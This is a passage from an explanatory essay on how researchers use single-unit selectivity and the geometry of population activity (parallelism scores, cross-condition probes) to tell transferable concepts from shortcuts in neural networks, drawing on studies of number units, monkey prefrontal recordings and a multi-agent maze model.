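# Telling a transferable concept from a shortcut by the geometry of a neural network's internal activity

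## Concepts, shortcuts and the activity of many units

An artificial neural network learns to sort images from labelled examples, which usually fit more than one sorting rule. A rule may use a transferable concept, a property that still predicts the label when circumstances change. Or it may use a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many known failures under the name "shortcut learning". One network recognised cows by the grass around them, and another diagnosed pneumonia partly by a metal token that showed which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both did well on the usual tests. Researchers have since tried to detect such rules by examining a network's internal activity, both in single units and in the way many units together arrange the inputs.

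### One training set, two rules

Suppose an engineer trains a classifier to answer "square" or "circle" on images in which every square is red and every circle is blue. A rule that uses shape scores 100%, and so does a rule that answers "square" for anything red. Both also score 100% on the usual test set, a random fifth of the images held out from training, because it too contains only red squares and blue circles. Adding more test images from the same source wouldn't help. Only blue squares and red circles separate the rules, because the colour rule misclassifies all of them and the shape rule gets them all right.

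In a small experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules could separate them (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller). The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers controlled for position.

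Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, turned the idea into a general design. They arranged all combinations of colour and shape in a grid and trained networks only on the diagonal, where each colour goes with exactly one shape. They then scored each network on the whole grid twice, once with colour as the right answer and once with shape. With $L$ values per property, a network that uses colour alone scores 100% on colour and $1/L$ on shape. A perfect colour rule and a perfect shape rule both reach zero error in training, but no network can score 100% on both tests, because the two sets of labels disagree everywhere off the diagonal. On pictures of simple symbols with three classes, all three architectures they tried scored close to 100% on colour, and two of them scored the predicted 33.3% on the other properties.

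That preference is strong but not guaranteed. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their runs from ten random starting points and saw little variation. But *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, for an agent trained by reward to reach a coloured object, changing the random seed was enough to switch its preference from colour to shape. So knowing the training data and the architecture is not enough to tell which rule a particular network has learned.

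The gap between test score and later performance can be large. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given problem. Its $R^2$, the share of variation that the predictions account for, was 0.85 on ordinary test problems. The researchers then stretched the numerical values in those problems in a way that changes neither algorithm's behaviour. The correct answers stayed the same, but $R^2$ fell to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both sets, so choosing by ordinary test score would have favoured the model that did worse on the stretched problems. The problem also occurs in image networks without such an artificial set-up. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures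 from Representational Geometry Markers*, varied training settings such as the learning rate and obtained networks with nearly identical training and test accuracy that differed markedly on classes absent from their training.

### A vocabulary for activity inside a network

A unit is one artificial neuron, and its activation is the single number it gives for a particular input. A condition is one combination of input properties, such as "red square". Imagine a layer with just two units, whose average activations under the four conditions are these:

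| Condition | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | In the training set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red square | 6 | 3 | yes |
| Blue circle | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Blue square | 2 | 5 | no |
| Red circle | 5 | 1 | no |

Unit 1 responds mostly to colour: red adds 4 to its activation and squareness adds only 1. Unit 2 gains 2 from a square and loses 2 from red, so it gives the same value for a red square as for a blue circle. No threshold on either unit separates squares from circles under all four conditions. The two units together do separate them, because unit 1 plus twice unit 2 is 12 for both squares and 7 for both circles. When the joint activity of several units carries information in this way, it is called a population code.

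Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, describe such codes as shapes in a space with one axis per unit, where each input is a point. The toy layer's space is a flat sheet with two axes, while the space for a layer of a real network has hundreds or thousands. Neuroscientists adopted this picture because brain cells often respond to several properties at once, as both toy units do. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that in artificial networks, too, the activity of single neurons is often not enough to explain a computation, and that population codes should have their own level of analysis.

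In this space a property has a coding direction, the direction along which activity moves when the property changes. The step from circle to square is $(6,3)-(5,1)=(1,2)$ among red inputs and $(2,5)-(1,3)=(1,2)$ among blue inputs. The cosine between the two steps, known as the parallelism score, is therefore 1, its maximum. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, also define the shape direction as a difference between average activities. Their example also uses red and blue squares and circles.

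A linear probe is a simple classifier, a weighted sum with a threshold. A researcher fits it to the activity of a frozen network, whose own weights stay fixed, to read out a property. A probe for shape fitted only to the red inputs can take the weights 1 and 2 with a threshold of 9.5, halfway between 7 and 12. It then sorts the blue inputs correctly, although none were used to fit it. Accuracy on conditions left out of the fitting is called cross-condition generalisation. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), who recorded from monkeys' brains, distinguished it from the usual check, in which the researcher fits the probe to some trials from every condition and tests it on further trials from those same conditions. A probe can pass the usual check even if the conditions lie at random places in the space.

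If we instead fit the probe to the original training set, it has only red squares at $(6,3)$ and blue circles at $(1,3)$ to learn from, which differ by $(5,0)$. The natural probe puts all its weight on unit 1, with a threshold of 3.5. It sorts the training images perfectly, but it mistakes a blue square (unit 1 at 2) for a circle and a red circle (unit 1 at 5) for a square. The layer is unchanged and still encodes shape cleanly, but the probe relies on colour. The same thing can happen to the network's own output layer, which also computes weighted sums fitted to confounded data.

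Averages also leave out the variation within a class. Squares differ in size, position and tilt, so their points form a cloud, and so do those of the circles. Researchers call the cloud for one class its class manifold, although, as Chung and Abbott note, such clouds often aren't manifolds in the mathematical sense. Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary fits between their clouds. In the training set, the "square" cloud lies entirely around $(6,3)$. Adding blue squares gives it a second part around $(2,5)$, and a boundary that used to fit may now cut through the cloud. Clouds that are equally easy to separate can still differ in size and in effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions of spread that matter for classification.

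### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their account, only some of all possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also pass the ordinary test. This last group contains both the shortcuts and the intended solution. People decide which solution is the intended one. If the engineer had wanted to sort by colour instead of shape, colour would be the concept and shape the shortcut, even with the same training images.

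A formal version needs three quantities: the label $y$, the core feature $c$ (shape) and another cue $s$ (colour). The cue offers a shortcut if

$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid s) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y) \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid c, s) = P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid c).$$

Colour helps predict the label during training, but in deployment it adds no information about the label once the shape is known. The network takes the shortcut if its answers depend on $s$.

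Tanaka and colleagues' first condition is stricter: the cue must add information during training beyond what the core feature supplies. Colour fails this condition because shape already determines every label, so their definition excludes the plainest example of a shortcut and is too narrow for the present purpose. The set-up in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) fits better: the core feature is fully informative, and the label and the other cue are correlated in training but independent at test. The drawback of the looser definition is that, when shape determines the label, the second condition holds in every environment, including one where all squares are still red and the colour rule still works. Relying on colour does harm only when the link between colour and shape weakens or reverses. According to *Deciphering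 Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers still have no unified formal definition, and some prefer a causal one, in which a shortcut is any feature whose correlation with the label is not causal.

### Four kinds of new condition

"Out-of-distribution" is the usual term for test data that differ systematically from the training data. The term covers at least four situations, and a network can succeed in one and fail in another.

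Unseen combinations put familiar properties together in a new way. For example, an engineer might train a network on red squares, red circles and blue squares, then test it on blue circles. The cross-condition tests of Bernardi and colleagues also use unseen combinations, but these are new only to the probe, because the monkeys had met every condition.

A reversed correlation need not involve new combinations. Suppose 95% of squares in training are red and 95% of circles are blue, and these proportions swap in deployment. Every combination has occurred before, but the accuracy of a rule that predicts shape from colour falls from 95% to 5%. A milder shift only breaks the correlation, so that colour and shape vary independently. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) gives a natural example, in which waterbirds appear mostly against water in the training photographs and later appear on land. In the fully confounded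 example, with two colours and two shapes, blue squares and red circles are both unseen combinations and reversals of the correlation, so a failure on them doesn't show which of the two caused it. Larger grids can separate the two. Scimeca and colleagues scored networks evenly over all nine cells of a three-by-three grid, where most cells are new combinations but colour carries no information about shape.

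Entirely new classes need a different test, because a network that can only output "square" or "circle" has no correct answer for a triangle or a star. Researchers freeze the network, train a new linear probe on its activity, and measure how well the probe separates the new classes. Chou and colleagues did this with networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on other datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has no classes in common with it. A layer that distinguishes squares from circles perfectly but discards everything else about outline could do badly on this test, even if it doesn't use colour as a shortcut.

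ImageNet-C, a standard test that Geirhos and colleagues list, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ordinary photographs without changing their classes. It may not reliably detect shortcuts like the red-square one. Heavy blur rounds off a square's corners but leaves it red, so a colour rule may well still work on images where a shape rule fails.

### Reasons to look inside

An engineer who already had labelled blue squares and red circles could answer the question by testing on them. But often nobody knows which conditions will cause failure, and *ShortcutProbe* stresses that the cues a model encodes are hard to identify when the data carry no labels for them. A second reason to examine internal activity is that many methods for monitoring or steering AI systems rely on directions that linear probes extract from it, as Yang and colleagues point out. A monitor built on a direction that mixes the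 concept with a shortcut will fail where the shortcut fails.

Researchers disagree about which internal sign to trust. Some look for selective units, single units whose activation changes reliably with a property, such as the number-selective units whose history Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) recount in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*. Bernardi and colleagues treat a property as a concept when its coding directions are parallel across conditions, so that a probe fitted under some conditions works under the others. Chou and colleagues examine class manifolds, the clouds of activity for each class, and take too great a loss of variety within them as a warning that the features will transfer badly. An objection to all three approaches is that a concept can be present in the activity while the network's answers depend on something else. This objection draws support from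 Hermann and Lampinen (2020), who could still read properties irrelevant to the task out of trained networks in *What shapes feature representations?*.

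## The view that selective units reveal a concept

The most direct sign of a concept would be a single unit that represents it. If one unit responds strongly to squares of any colour and weakly to everything else, a researcher can find it without fitting a probe and can reasonably call it a square unit. They can then count such units in a layer, follow them through training, and remove them by setting their activations to zero. Removal provides the strongest evidence because, if it causes errors, the output depended on the unit, whereas a linear probe shows only that information is present.

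This view has a precedent in neuroscience. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) recounts that monkeys and crows have brain cells that respond most to a particular number of items, and that such cells exist even in animals never trained to count.

There is also evidence that a network's own units matter, and not only the arrangement of points in activity space. Rotating that space makes each new axis a mixture of the old units, but it doesn't change the distances between points or what a linear probe can read out. Measures that ignore rotation therefore can't detect whether the original units are special. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, tested whether they are by using image networks to predict one person's brain activity. They ranked the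 units by their weight in the prediction, repeated the prediction with only the top few per cent, and did the same after a random rotation. In many of the networks, though not all, the predictive information was more concentrated in the original units than in the rotated axes, so those units aren't an arbitrary choice of axes. But the comparison measures resemblance to a brain, and units could resemble brain cells without keeping their meaning under new conditions.

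### How researchers test a unit

Much of the evidence concerns number, meaning how many dots an image contains. Number is a useful test case because more dots usually means more total area, tighter spacing and a wider spread, and a network could use any of these as a shortcut.

*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) describes the procedure that Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder introduced for networks in 2019, following experiments on monkeys. The procedure uses three sets of images. The standard set shows circular dots of random size and spacing. In the first control set, total dot area and density are the same for every number. In the second, the dots have various shapes, and the outline around the whole group always encloses the same area.

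A two-way analysis of variance then splits each unit's activation into parts. For image $k$ with number $i$ from set $j$,

$$x_{ijk} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

where $\mu$ is the unit's overall mean, $\alpha_i$ the effect of number, $\beta_j$ the effect of the image set, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ the leftover variation between images of the same kind. The interaction $\gamma_{ij}$ is the extent to which the effect of number differs from one set to another. Each effect gets a p-value, the probability of a result at least that large if the effect did not exist. A unit counts as number-selective if $p<0.01$ for number and $p>0.01$ for both the image set and the interaction.

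If a unit responds to total dot area rather than number, its activation rises with number in the standard set but stays flat in the first control set, where area is constant. With enough images, the interaction between number and image set becomes significant, and the unit correctly fails the test for number selectivity.

The criterion can miss a concept that is present. In the two-unit layer described earlier, both units respond to colour as well as shape, so neither qualifies as a shape unit. The count of shape units would be zero, even though the two units together separate squares from circles.

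It can also fail to exclude a shortcut, because $p>0.01$ means only that no effect was detected with these images, not that none exists. For example, holding total area constant doesn't hold total perimeter constant. For equal-sized round dots, perimeter then grows with the square root of their number, so four times as many dots have twice the perimeter. A unit that responds to perimeter would therefore respond to number in the first control set as well. Only a difference in slope between the sets would show that it was responding to perimeter, and that difference is easy to miss in a small sample.

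Networks do pick up perimeter as a cue. In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019) trained 144 networks on unlabelled dot images, then added a linear classifier to judge which of two images had more dots. After one pass through the training images, the judgements followed total perimeter more closely than number, but after 200 passes they followed number most closely.

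### Number units in trained and untrained networks

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder trained their network only to recognise objects in photographs. They then showed it 336 dot images, seven for each of 16 numbers (from 1 to 30) in each of three image sets. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed the test for number selectivity. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it, much like cells in the monkey brain. The researchers concluded that a sense of number had emerged spontaneously from learning to see.

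Zhang and Wu repeated the analysis with more images. With 20 images per combination, only about 2% of units were selective, and with 80, none were. They then gave the original 336 images to an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. In this network, 12.8% of units were selective, and their response curves also resembled those of the monkey cells.

Others have confirmed the result for untrained networks. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (Mistry, Strock and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kim and colleagues found similar units in randomly initialised networks in 2021 and argued that object training was irrelevant to their first appearance. Nasr and Nieder, from the group that made the original claim, found that 10.5% of units were selective in a trained network and 16.9% in the same network before training.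 The untrained units were much less consistent, and more of them preferred the smallest or largest number shown. Still, if random weights produce more selective units than training, the count can't be evidence that a network has learned a concept.

It is less clear why the units vanish in larger samples. Zhang and Wu attribute the original finding to chance, because the sample was far too small for so many units. But chance alone doesn't fit the numbers well. A unit whose activity had nothing to do with number or image set would pass about 1% of the time at any sample size. The original 9.6% is too high for that, and the final zero is too low. It seems more likely that the units did respond to the number of dots, but also slightly to size or layout, and that only the larger samples revealed this. This argument assumes that the p-values are accurate for network activations, which they may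 not be.

Nasr and Nieder used 600 images with zero to four dots, or 40 per combination if the split was even, so their 10.5% is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Wu's steep decline. The small numbers of dots may explain part of the difference, since Zhang and Wu saw clearer response curves for 1, 2 and 4. Nasr and Nieder also went beyond counting selective units by training a classifier on them to judge whether two images contained the same number of dots. It was right 80% of the time, against a chance level of 50%, and did about as well on each control set alone (79.3% and 80.3%). When they silenced the units that responded most strongly to zero dots, the classifier had specific trouble recognising empty images.

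This shows that the selective units carry usable information about number. A stricter test would fit the classifier to one image set and score it on another. The classifier's errors after silencing also don't show that the original object-recognition network used these units for anything, because the researchers had built the classifier to read these particular units.

### Selective units in a network trained on number

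Zhang and Wu next trained a network with the same architecture to name the number of dots, using 9,600 images from the three sets. It scored 95.6% on new images from the same source, and 68.4% of the units in its last convolutional layer were selective. This time the units remained selective in larger samples, so the criterion can be met.

The researchers then increased the variation in object size by 50% and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell to 64.2%. When they repeated the selectivity test on the new images, the share of selective units fell steadily as the sample size grew, and reached zero.

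| Network and test images | Images per combination | Selective units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on objects | 7 | 9.6% |
| Trained on objects | 20 | about 2% |
| Trained on objects | 80 | none |
| Untrained | 7 | 12.8% |
| Trained on number, familiar range of sizes | 100 | about 60% |
| Trained on number, wider range of sizes | 100 | none |

So most units can be selective while the network depends on something that fails outside its training conditions. This can happen because "does not respond to size" means only that the unit's response didn't change noticeably across the sizes shown. If the only test images were red squares and blue circles, a unit that responded only to colour would pass as a shape unit. The dot images were far better balanced than that, but they also covered a limited range.

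The term "shortcut" only partly fits the network's rule. Its 64.2% accuracy is well above the 6% expected from guessing among 16 numbers, and the wrong answers that Zhang and Wu plot cluster around a single peak. Their experiment also doesn't identify the cue that misled the network. Accuracy stayed high for 1, 2 and 4 dots, and the units that preferred those numbers kept their characteristic response curves. For larger numbers, accuracy fell and the curves lost their characteristic shape.

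This result partly supports the view, since performance held up where selectivity survived the change in size. But Zhang and Wu needed labelled images from the new conditions to see this. The test an engineer could have run beforehand, on familiar sizes, gave no warning of failure at new ones. The test can also miss information, because with the wider range of sizes no unit passed at the largest sample, yet the network still named most numbers correctly.

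### Following units through training

Mistry and colleagues studied what happens to units that are selective for number before a network learns about number. Their network had four layers modelled on areas of the primate brain and had already learned to recognise objects. They trained it to label images of one to nine dots, balancing dot size, area, density and spread so that no single cue consistently correlated with number. Accuracy on new dot arrangements rose from 13.1%, close to chance, to 77.0% after one pass through the data and 99.6% after 50.

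In the last layer, only 2.9% of the original number units kept their preferred number, while 17% switched to another number and 80% stopped being selective. Over half of the selective units at any stage of training were transient, and the turnover continued even after accuracy had levelled off. A researcher's label for a unit may therefore be wrong a few passes later.

Mistry and colleagues also removed the units that had kept their preference. Accuracy stayed at 99.7% without those units and dropped to 25% when only they were left. The researchers conclude that the early number units are not critical to the trained network. This is probably right, but the removal is weaker evidence for it than it looks. By the strict criterion, the persistent units made up about 0.2% of the last layer, or about 50 of roughly 25,000 units. Many networks could lose 50 units from a layer that size without harm,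 whatever the units responded to.

The make-up of the trained layer is more informative. The published shares imply that only about one unit in seven was selective in the strict sense after training. Most of the rest responded to size or layout as well as number. Zhang and Wu's network had 68.4% selective units but was less accurate on familiar images than this one. The two experiments differ in architecture, range of numbers and image sets, so the shares aren't directly comparable, but they don't support the idea that a network that has learned a property well will consist mostly of units that respond to that property alone.

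Mistry and colleagues used another single-unit measure that comes closer to a test for a concept. For each number unit, they ranked the nine numbers by how strongly the unit responded, and checked whether the ranking was the same under all eight image conditions. In the last layer, agreement rose during training from 0.34 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. A unit can score well even if larger dots raise all its responses, so it need not respond to number alone. Only the order has to stay the same across conditions, and a readout of number depends on that consistency. However, the network was trained on all eight conditions, so the score doesn't show that the order would hold in a new one.

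### Removing units that track a partner

The removal experiments on number units involved either a tiny group of units or a classifier added afterwards. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, went further with a network that had learned the task itself. Their system controls several simulated agents that search a maze together for a hidden target. One module keeps track of where an agent and its partner are. It receives the starting positions and movements of both, and learns to predict three things: the agent's own position, the partner's position and the distance between them. Its training loss is the sum of the three errors,

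$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{partner}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}}.$$

After training, the researchers mapped where in the maze each unit was active. Some units responded to the observing agent's own location, some to its partner's and some to both. To separate these types, the researchers compared situations in which only the observer moved, only the partner moved, both moved or neither moved. A partner unit became active when the partner crossed a certain area and stayed largely inactive when only the observer moved. Other units responded to the partner's distance. Some were active when the partner was near, some at medium range and some when it was far away, and together they covered all the distances that the agents encountered.

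The share of units specialised for either agent's location grew during training while the loss on held-out data fell. The researchers removed 20 distance-tuned units and compared the result with the intact network and with removals of 20 random units, using 50 test episodes for each. Distance predictions were clearly worse without the distance-tuned units than in either comparison. Removing partner units from an earlier layer worsened the position predictions.

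The behaviour of the partner units across the four situations is the best evidence here for a transferable concept. A unit that follows the partner whether or not the observer moves has separated two properties that could easily have become entangled. The tiling is weaker evidence because it covers only distances from the training range. A unit tuned to "far" might respond to all distances beyond that range or to none.

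The growth of specialised units as the loss falls is weak evidence of a concept, since almost anything that training builds up, including a shortcut, would grow in the same way. The word "emergence" also overstates the result, because partner position and distance were training targets, and Fang and colleagues counted this stage of training as successful only once distinct partner-tuned populations had appeared.

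Removing the 20 units shows that the network's distance estimate depends on them more than on random units, so the network uses the information they carry. It doesn't show that the units code distance in a form that transfers. Suppose the two agents had always started side by side and drifted apart, so that elapsed time predicted their separation. Units that tracked time would then look tuned to distance, their preferred distances would cover the range, and removing them would ruin the predictions. To rule that out, we'd have to change the link between time and distance and see whether the units kept their preferred distances.

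Fang and colleagues did test whether the whole system transfers. It kept its advantage over simpler methods when they moved it from mazes of 29 by 29 cells to unfamiliar ones of 39 by 39. But the system also includes a map builder, a communication channel and a conventional route planner, and any of them could account for the success.

### Does selectivity help a network generalise?

An older dispute concerns units that respond to one class of image more than to the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), measured this with an index,

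$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's mean activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its mean for all the others. They removed units from image classifiers and found that the index was a poor guide to how much accuracy would suffer. Networks that had memorised random labels were also more fragile when they lost single units than networks that had learned real ones.

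In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested whether a network needs selective units to learn well, even if no particular unit matters much. They added a term to the training loss that pushed selectivity up or down. They could lower selectivity a good deal with little or no loss of test accuracy, and in one case with a gain, but raising it reduced accuracy.

The maze experiment, where the tuned units mattered more than random ones, does not necessarily contradict this result, because the two measured different things. Fang and colleagues chose units by their response to distance and then checked the one output that gives the distance. A classifier's hidden units feed many outputs through further layers, so other units can more easily compensate when some are lost.

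The experiments in this dispute give only limited evidence about how to tell concepts from shortcuts. They measured generalisation as accuracy on held-out images from the same source, and a network can pass that test by using a shortcut. The selectivity index also doesn't control for other properties, so a unit that responds to red gets a high score for the class "square" if all the squares are red. The results are evidence against using class selectivity as a sign of a good network, but they don't show whether units that pass a well-controlled test would transfer better.

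More recent evidence suggests that the training method affects how specialised units become. Robinson and Bonner compared vision transformers, a common type of image network, that had the same architecture but were trained differently. The information that predicted brain activity was more concentrated in a few units after training on images paired with text, or on images without labels, than after ordinary training on labelled photographs. Two networks that had learned the same concept could therefore have different numbers of specialised units because of how they were trained.

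## The view that parallel coding directions reveal a concept

From recordings of monkeys' brains, Bernardi and colleagues developed the view that a network carries a concept when a property has the same coding direction whatever else varies. They call such a property "abstract". Shape met this condition in the two-unit layer, although both units also responded to colour, so on this view a network doesn't need selective units to carry a concept. In the monkey data, neurons that responded to only one property were rare, and the abstract codes depended on them no more than on other neurons.

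Research on language had already found a similar pattern. Simple networks trained on large amounts of text learn a vector, a list of numbers, for each word. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is much the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

### Measuring whether a direction carries over

Suppose an experiment has eight conditions, and a property divides them into two groups of four. To compute the parallelism score, Bernardi and colleagues pair each condition in one group with a condition in the other, subtract one average activity from the other, and scale the result to length one. This gives four coding directions, $v_1$ to $v_4$. The score is the average cosine between them, and since there are 24 ways to pair the conditions, the researchers take the highest:

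$$\text{PS} = \max_{\text{pairings}} \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i<j} v_i \cdot v_j$$

They take the maximum because they didn't want to assume which conditions belong together. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) uses a stricter version, in which the two conditions in a pair differ only in the property itself. With two shapes and two colours, there is only one cosine to compute, the one worked out earlier for the two-unit layer.

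To measure cross-condition generalisation, the researcher leaves out one of the four conditions in each group, fits a linear probe to the remaining six, and tests its accuracy on the two left out. The final figure is the average accuracy over all 16 such splits for one property. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses the same three-and-one split on language models.

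An accuracy of 60%, for example, means little without a null model, because eight points scattered at random will sometimes line up by chance. Bernardi and colleagues therefore moved the eight averages to random positions with the same overall spread, randomly rotated the noise around each one without changing its shape, and recomputed the accuracy, repeating this many times. Ordinary decoding usually still works when the conditions are placed at random, so being decodable is not enough for a property to pass this control.

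### A worked example

Let the average activity in a layer be

$$x = a\,s\,e_1 + b\,c\,e_2 + g\,s\,c\,e_3$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a square and $-1$ for a circle, $c$ is $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, and $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are perpendicular directions of length one, each of which may involve many units. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the shape and colour signals. The last term is an interaction: it pushes red squares and blue circles one way along $e_3$, and blue squares and red circles the other way.

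The step from circle to square is $2a\,e_1 + 2g\,e_3$ among red inputs and $2a\,e_1 - 2g\,e_3$ among blue ones. The cosine between the two steps is

$$\alpha = \frac{a^2 - g^2}{a^2 + g^2}$$

Only the interaction lowers the score for shape. The colour signal $b$ does not affect it, so a layer can have a perfect score even if it responds far more strongly to colour than to shape.

Yang and colleagues derived a formula for what this does to a probe. If we fit a probe for shape to red inputs and test it on blue ones, its error is approximately

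$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here $\lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert$ is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, $\sigma$ is the noise along the probe's direction, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For new red inputs the same expression applies with $\alpha = 1$ and the distance between red shapes. With $a = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the results are:

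| Interaction $g$ | Parallelism score | Fitted to red, tested on blue | Fitted to red, tested on red | Fitted to both, tested on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2.3% error | 2.3% error | 2.3% error |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 9.0% error | 1.3% error | 2.3% error |
| 1 | 0 | 50% error | 0.2% error | 2.3% error |

As the interaction grows, it pushes red squares and red circles further apart, so a probe that tells them apart makes fewer mistakes, and decoding within one colour improves tenfold. But the interaction pushes blue squares and blue circles apart in a different direction, so the same probe becomes useless for them.

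The last column would mislead a researcher in a different way, because it doesn't change. A probe fitted to both colours can give $e_3$ no weight and read shape along $e_1$, which works equally well in every row. So even when transfer is poor, the layer can have a direction for shape that works in both colours, but someone who has seen only red inputs is unlikely to find it.

The interaction also has a benefit. With $g = 0$, no linear probe can separate red squares and blue circles from the other two conditions. With $g = 0.5$, a probe that reads along $e_3$ does it with about 16% error, and transfer for shape is still fairly good. Bernardi and colleagues measure this kind of flexibility by shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy of linear probes over all the ways to split the conditions into equal halves. This average tends to fall as cross-condition generalisation rises, but their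 simulations show a wide range of mildly distorted codes in which both are high.

### When a perfect score doesn't transfer

Parallel directions make transfer likely but don't guarantee it. In the two-unit layer described at the start, changing blue to red moved the activity by $(4,-2)$, which is perpendicular to the shape step $(1,2)$, so a threshold of 9.5 on unit 1 plus twice unit 2 worked for both colours. If red instead added 4 to both units, the shape step would still be $(1,2)$ in both colours and the score would still be 1. But the weighted sum would now be 7 and 12 for blue circles and squares, and 19 and 24 for red ones. A probe fitted to red inputs would have a threshold of 21.5 and classify every blue input as a circle.

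The formula of Yang and colleagues doesn't detect this failure, because they measure the blue inputs from their own midpoint, which amounts to resetting the threshold for each colour. This is often reasonable. If squares and circles are equally common among the blue inputs, the midpoint is the inputs' overall average, which can be found without labelling any shapes. But a layer can then have both a low error in the formula and a low cross-condition accuracy.

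Transfer can also be poor when the two classes lie close together in the new condition. If blue squares and blue circles were only a quarter as far apart as the red ones in the first row of the table, the error on blue would be about 31%, even at a score of 1. Bernardi and colleagues list both problems and add that unevenly shaped noise can tilt a probe away from the line between two averages.

Their maximum over pairings causes another problem when testing for shortcuts. In the worked example, we could pair red squares with blue circles, and blue squares with red circles. The cosine between those two steps is $(a^2-b^2)/(a^2+b^2)$. With $a = g = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, their score would be 0.6, although shape doesn't transfer from red to blue at all. A test of whether shape transfers between colours should pair conditions that share a colour.

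### Monkeys and handwritten digits

In the experiment behind these measures, two monkeys looked at one of four abstract images and then had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct answers earned a drink for two of the images but not for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the required action switched for all four images without any signal. The monkeys usually got the first trial after a switch wrong. They then performed above chance on images they hadn't seen since the switch, so they apparently inferred that the whole set of rules had changed.

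The set of rules in force, which Bernardi and colleagues call the context, is a good candidate for an abstract property because nothing in an image reveals it. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to context, reward and action, and most of the others have no obvious meaning. The researchers tested all 35 on the activity of 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex.

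Ordinary probes could decode most of the splits, but very few splits passed the cross-condition test. Around the start of a trial, before the image could affect these areas, the previous trial's context and reward passed in all three areas, and its action passed in the two prefrontal ones. In the hippocampus, a probe could decode the previous action but did not generalize to new conditions.

Context shows the clearest contrast. Ordinary probes decoded it with about 90% accuracy both from one prefrontal area in this early period and from the other area in the following 0.9 seconds. Cross-condition accuracy was about 80% in the first case but at chance in the second, which matches the pattern in the table.

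Bernardi and colleagues also compared correct trials with errors. Cross-condition accuracy for context was significantly lower on error trials in all three areas, by 11, 7 and 7 percentage points, whereas ordinary decoding accuracy did not drop significantly. They take this as a sign that the geometry is related to performance. It may well be, but the data don't establish that cross-condition accuracy fell more than ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy fell by 7, 6 and 5 points, nearly as much in two of the areas, and its estimates were about three times as noisy.

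One test of the method used an artificial network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to classify each digit as odd or even and as above 4 or not. In the last hidden layer, probes could decode all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two equal groups almost perfectly, so decoding accuracy did not show which two splits the network had been trained on. The method's measures did identify them, because only the trained splits had a cross-condition accuracy above the null model, and they also had the highest parallelism scores.

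They did not, however, pick out a transferable concept of oddness. A probe fitted without the digit 7 can still classify 7 as odd, but only because the network had already learned from labelled examples to group 7 with 1, 3 and 5. That training gave the network no information that 9 is odd too, so it would represent a 9 according to its appearance. Bernardi and colleagues assume that success on conditions new only to the probe is a good proxy for success on conditions new to the animal, provided these aren't too different. In the digit network, that assumption fails for 9.

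A second network, trained by reward on a simulated version of the monkeys' task, gives better evidence that a network can learn an abstract variable without being taught it. In a considerable fraction of runs, context became abstract in the network's last layer, even though neither the inputs nor the outputs contained it. This variation between runs is consistent with *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, which argues that two animals can perform a task equally well, one by rote and the other by using its structure, and that the geometry of their prefrontal activity can reveal the difference.

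### Scores below chance

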